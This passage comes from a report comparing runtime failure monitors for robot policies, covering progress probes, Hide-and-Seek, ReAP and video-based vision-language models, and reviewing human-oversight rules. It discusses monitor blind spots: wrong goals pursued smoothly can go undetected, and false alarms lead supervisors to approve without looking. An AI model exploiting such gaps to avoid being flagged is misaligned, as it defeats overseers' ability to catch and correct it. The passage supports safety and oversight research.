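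In simulated tests where most failures were of the consistent kind, the fast detector caught 44 percent of failures, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent. The model needed video, since GPT-4o classified every successful run as a failure when given a single image. It also took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an urgent stop. Those results date from 2024. More recently, Park and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.712, compared with 0.843 for Hide-and-Seek.

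The next table sets the designs side by side. They come from different tests, so only large differences mean anything.

| Monitor | Training data | Warning | False alarms | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 300 successful demonstrations | 60% of the way through the run | threshold set for 5% | AUROC 0.909 to 0.900 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 210 successful and failed runs | 2–8% of the run before the failure starts | threshold set for 15–25% | balanced accuracy 0.852 to 0.834 (OpenVLA), 0.856 to 0.713 (π0.5) |
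| ReAP | 300 successful and failed runs | 5–8% of the run before the failure starts | 21 of 75 successes (OpenVLA), 3 of 90 (π0) | balanced accuracy 0.770 to 0.677 (OpenVLA) |
| GPT-4o on video | none, only a task description | after 12.9 seconds on a real robot | 9% in simulation, 0 of 10 on the robot | new object sizes and positions only |

ReAP's 21 false alarms come from one training run, with each threshold set for a 15 percent false alarm rate. Combining two detectors adds their false alarms together, which helps explain why the actual rate was 28 percent. ReAP's result on unfamiliar tasks is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers set the thresholds using successful runs of those same tasks. Hide-and-Seek used thresholds from familiar tasks, as a user facing a new task would have to. However, ReAP can monitor a policy it wasn't trained on. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.818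 on π0's runs when trained on OpenVLA's, compared with 0.865 when trained on π0's own.

### The case for reading the internals

Many researchers assume that overseeing such robots requires access to their activations. The argument depends on several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

Some harm is irreversible, so a monitor has to warn before the harm is visible. The argument for monitoring a policy's internals starts from this point, which is sound, but early warning doesn't always require internals. ReAP warned before the marked start of the failure using only the camera image and the proposed action, both of which are available outside the network.

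A robot's movements don't always reveal its goal. An arm reaching towards two bottles on a table may follow the same path for the first second whichever bottle it will pick up. The policy's activations could reveal the choice earlier, since π0.5's early layers represent which object to pick up before later layers represent where it is.

The argument also assumes that there is no easier way to learn the policy's goal. Most policies output no text about their goals, and when a policy does write out its reasoning, its movements don't always follow that reasoning.

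Finally, a person must be able to read the goal from the activations, and the policy must act on that goal. This requirement is the weakest part. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, probes identified the object named in a changed instruction, but the robots usually went for the original object. A monitor built on such a probe would not have flagged the error. Identifying the goal that the policy acts on requires causal tests, which so far cover only a few policies, a few pairs of objects and the first moments of a run.

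One objection to this kind of monitoring is that a robot's movements are visible, and engineers can limit its speed, force and workspace without interpreting its policy. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 1 metre per second to 0.25 reduces the energy of a collision to a sixteenth, regardless of why the policy produced the movement. Such a limit also doesn't depend on anyone labelling the policy's features correctly. Park and colleagues describe their detector as one component among others, such as hardware constraints, and not as a guarantee.

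However, checking physical limits doesn't show which goal the robot is pursuing or why. A care robot that slowly and gently puts the wrong pills into a cup stays within every limit on speed, force and space. Someone who knows the task could notice the mistake on camera without examining the model's internals, but the camera wouldn't show its cause. π0.5 may reach for the wrong place because it has memorised an old position or because it has failed to tell the object from others, and the correction that helped with the first error did nothing for the second.

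The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents usually draw. Examining the policy's internals is necessary when the robot's behavior would reveal a wrong goal too late, when physical limits on the robot would still allow harm, and when a person has to know the cause of a failure to prevent it from happening again.

### A failing task and a competently pursued wrong goal

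All of these monitors have been tested on task failure, but none has been tested specifically on a robot that smoothly pursues and achieves the wrong goal.

The two overlap in the data, because a run that ends with the wrong object in the basket counts as a failure. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a robot grasps the wrong object but then drops it and stalls, which gives a detector plenty of other evidence. Agia's consistent failures come closest to wrong goals carried out well, but they mostly involve robots that stall or drift. None of the studies reports a separate detection rate for wrong goals carried out well.

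There are reasons to expect a lower rate. If π0.5 is told to put a knife into a bowl but puts it into a drawer just as fluently, the progress estimate may still fall from 1 to 0 on schedule, in which case the score stays at zero. A detector trained on failed runs could recognise a wrong goal only if those runs included similar ones. A vision-language model that has the instruction can compare it with what happens, but it may detect the error only once the knife is in the drawer.

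Runs with a changed instruction, like those of Jiang and colleagues, would be a good test of whether a monitor detects wrong goals or only clumsiness. If the robot still goes for the original object, it fails the new instruction while moving competently, much as it would in a successful run with the original instruction. A monitor that detects wrong goals should give the two runs different scores.

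### What published requirements ask of human oversight

Rules and guidance for AI agents increasingly specify when a person must be involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard and override its outputs. Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user. Two common principles are that the amount of oversight should depend on how risky and reversible an action is, and that an agent should earn more autonomy by showing it is reliable.

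Software agents can often meet such requirements by pausing. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks the user to confirm actions with consequences in the real world. A robot policy that produces a new chunk of actions several times a second can't wait for approval of each one. Instead, a person can approve the task beforehand, and a runtime monitor can alert someone when the robot behaves unusually. Developers also need to plan how the robot stops, because an arm that freezes while tilting a full cup will keep spilling.

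Whether the arrangement works then depends on the rate of false alarms. The progress probe caught 64 percent of failures, with 5 percent false alarms. For a robot that fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, it would raise 32 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so three in five alarms would be false. Anthropic and Perplexity both warn that users of software agents start approving confirmation requests without looking when they get too many, and there is little reason to expect someone supervising a robot to be more patient.

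The person called also has to understand what the robot is doing. Members of China's AI Industry Development Alliance have committed to showing users the full chain of an agent's actions and flagging the critical ones. For π0.5, that chain consists of 350 numbers per chunk. A progress score shows that the run is behind schedule, and a failure score shows that it resembles earlier failures, but neither shows which object the arm is reaching for. Of the designs compared here, only the vision-language model can give a reason in words, and it infers that reason from the video, not from the policy.
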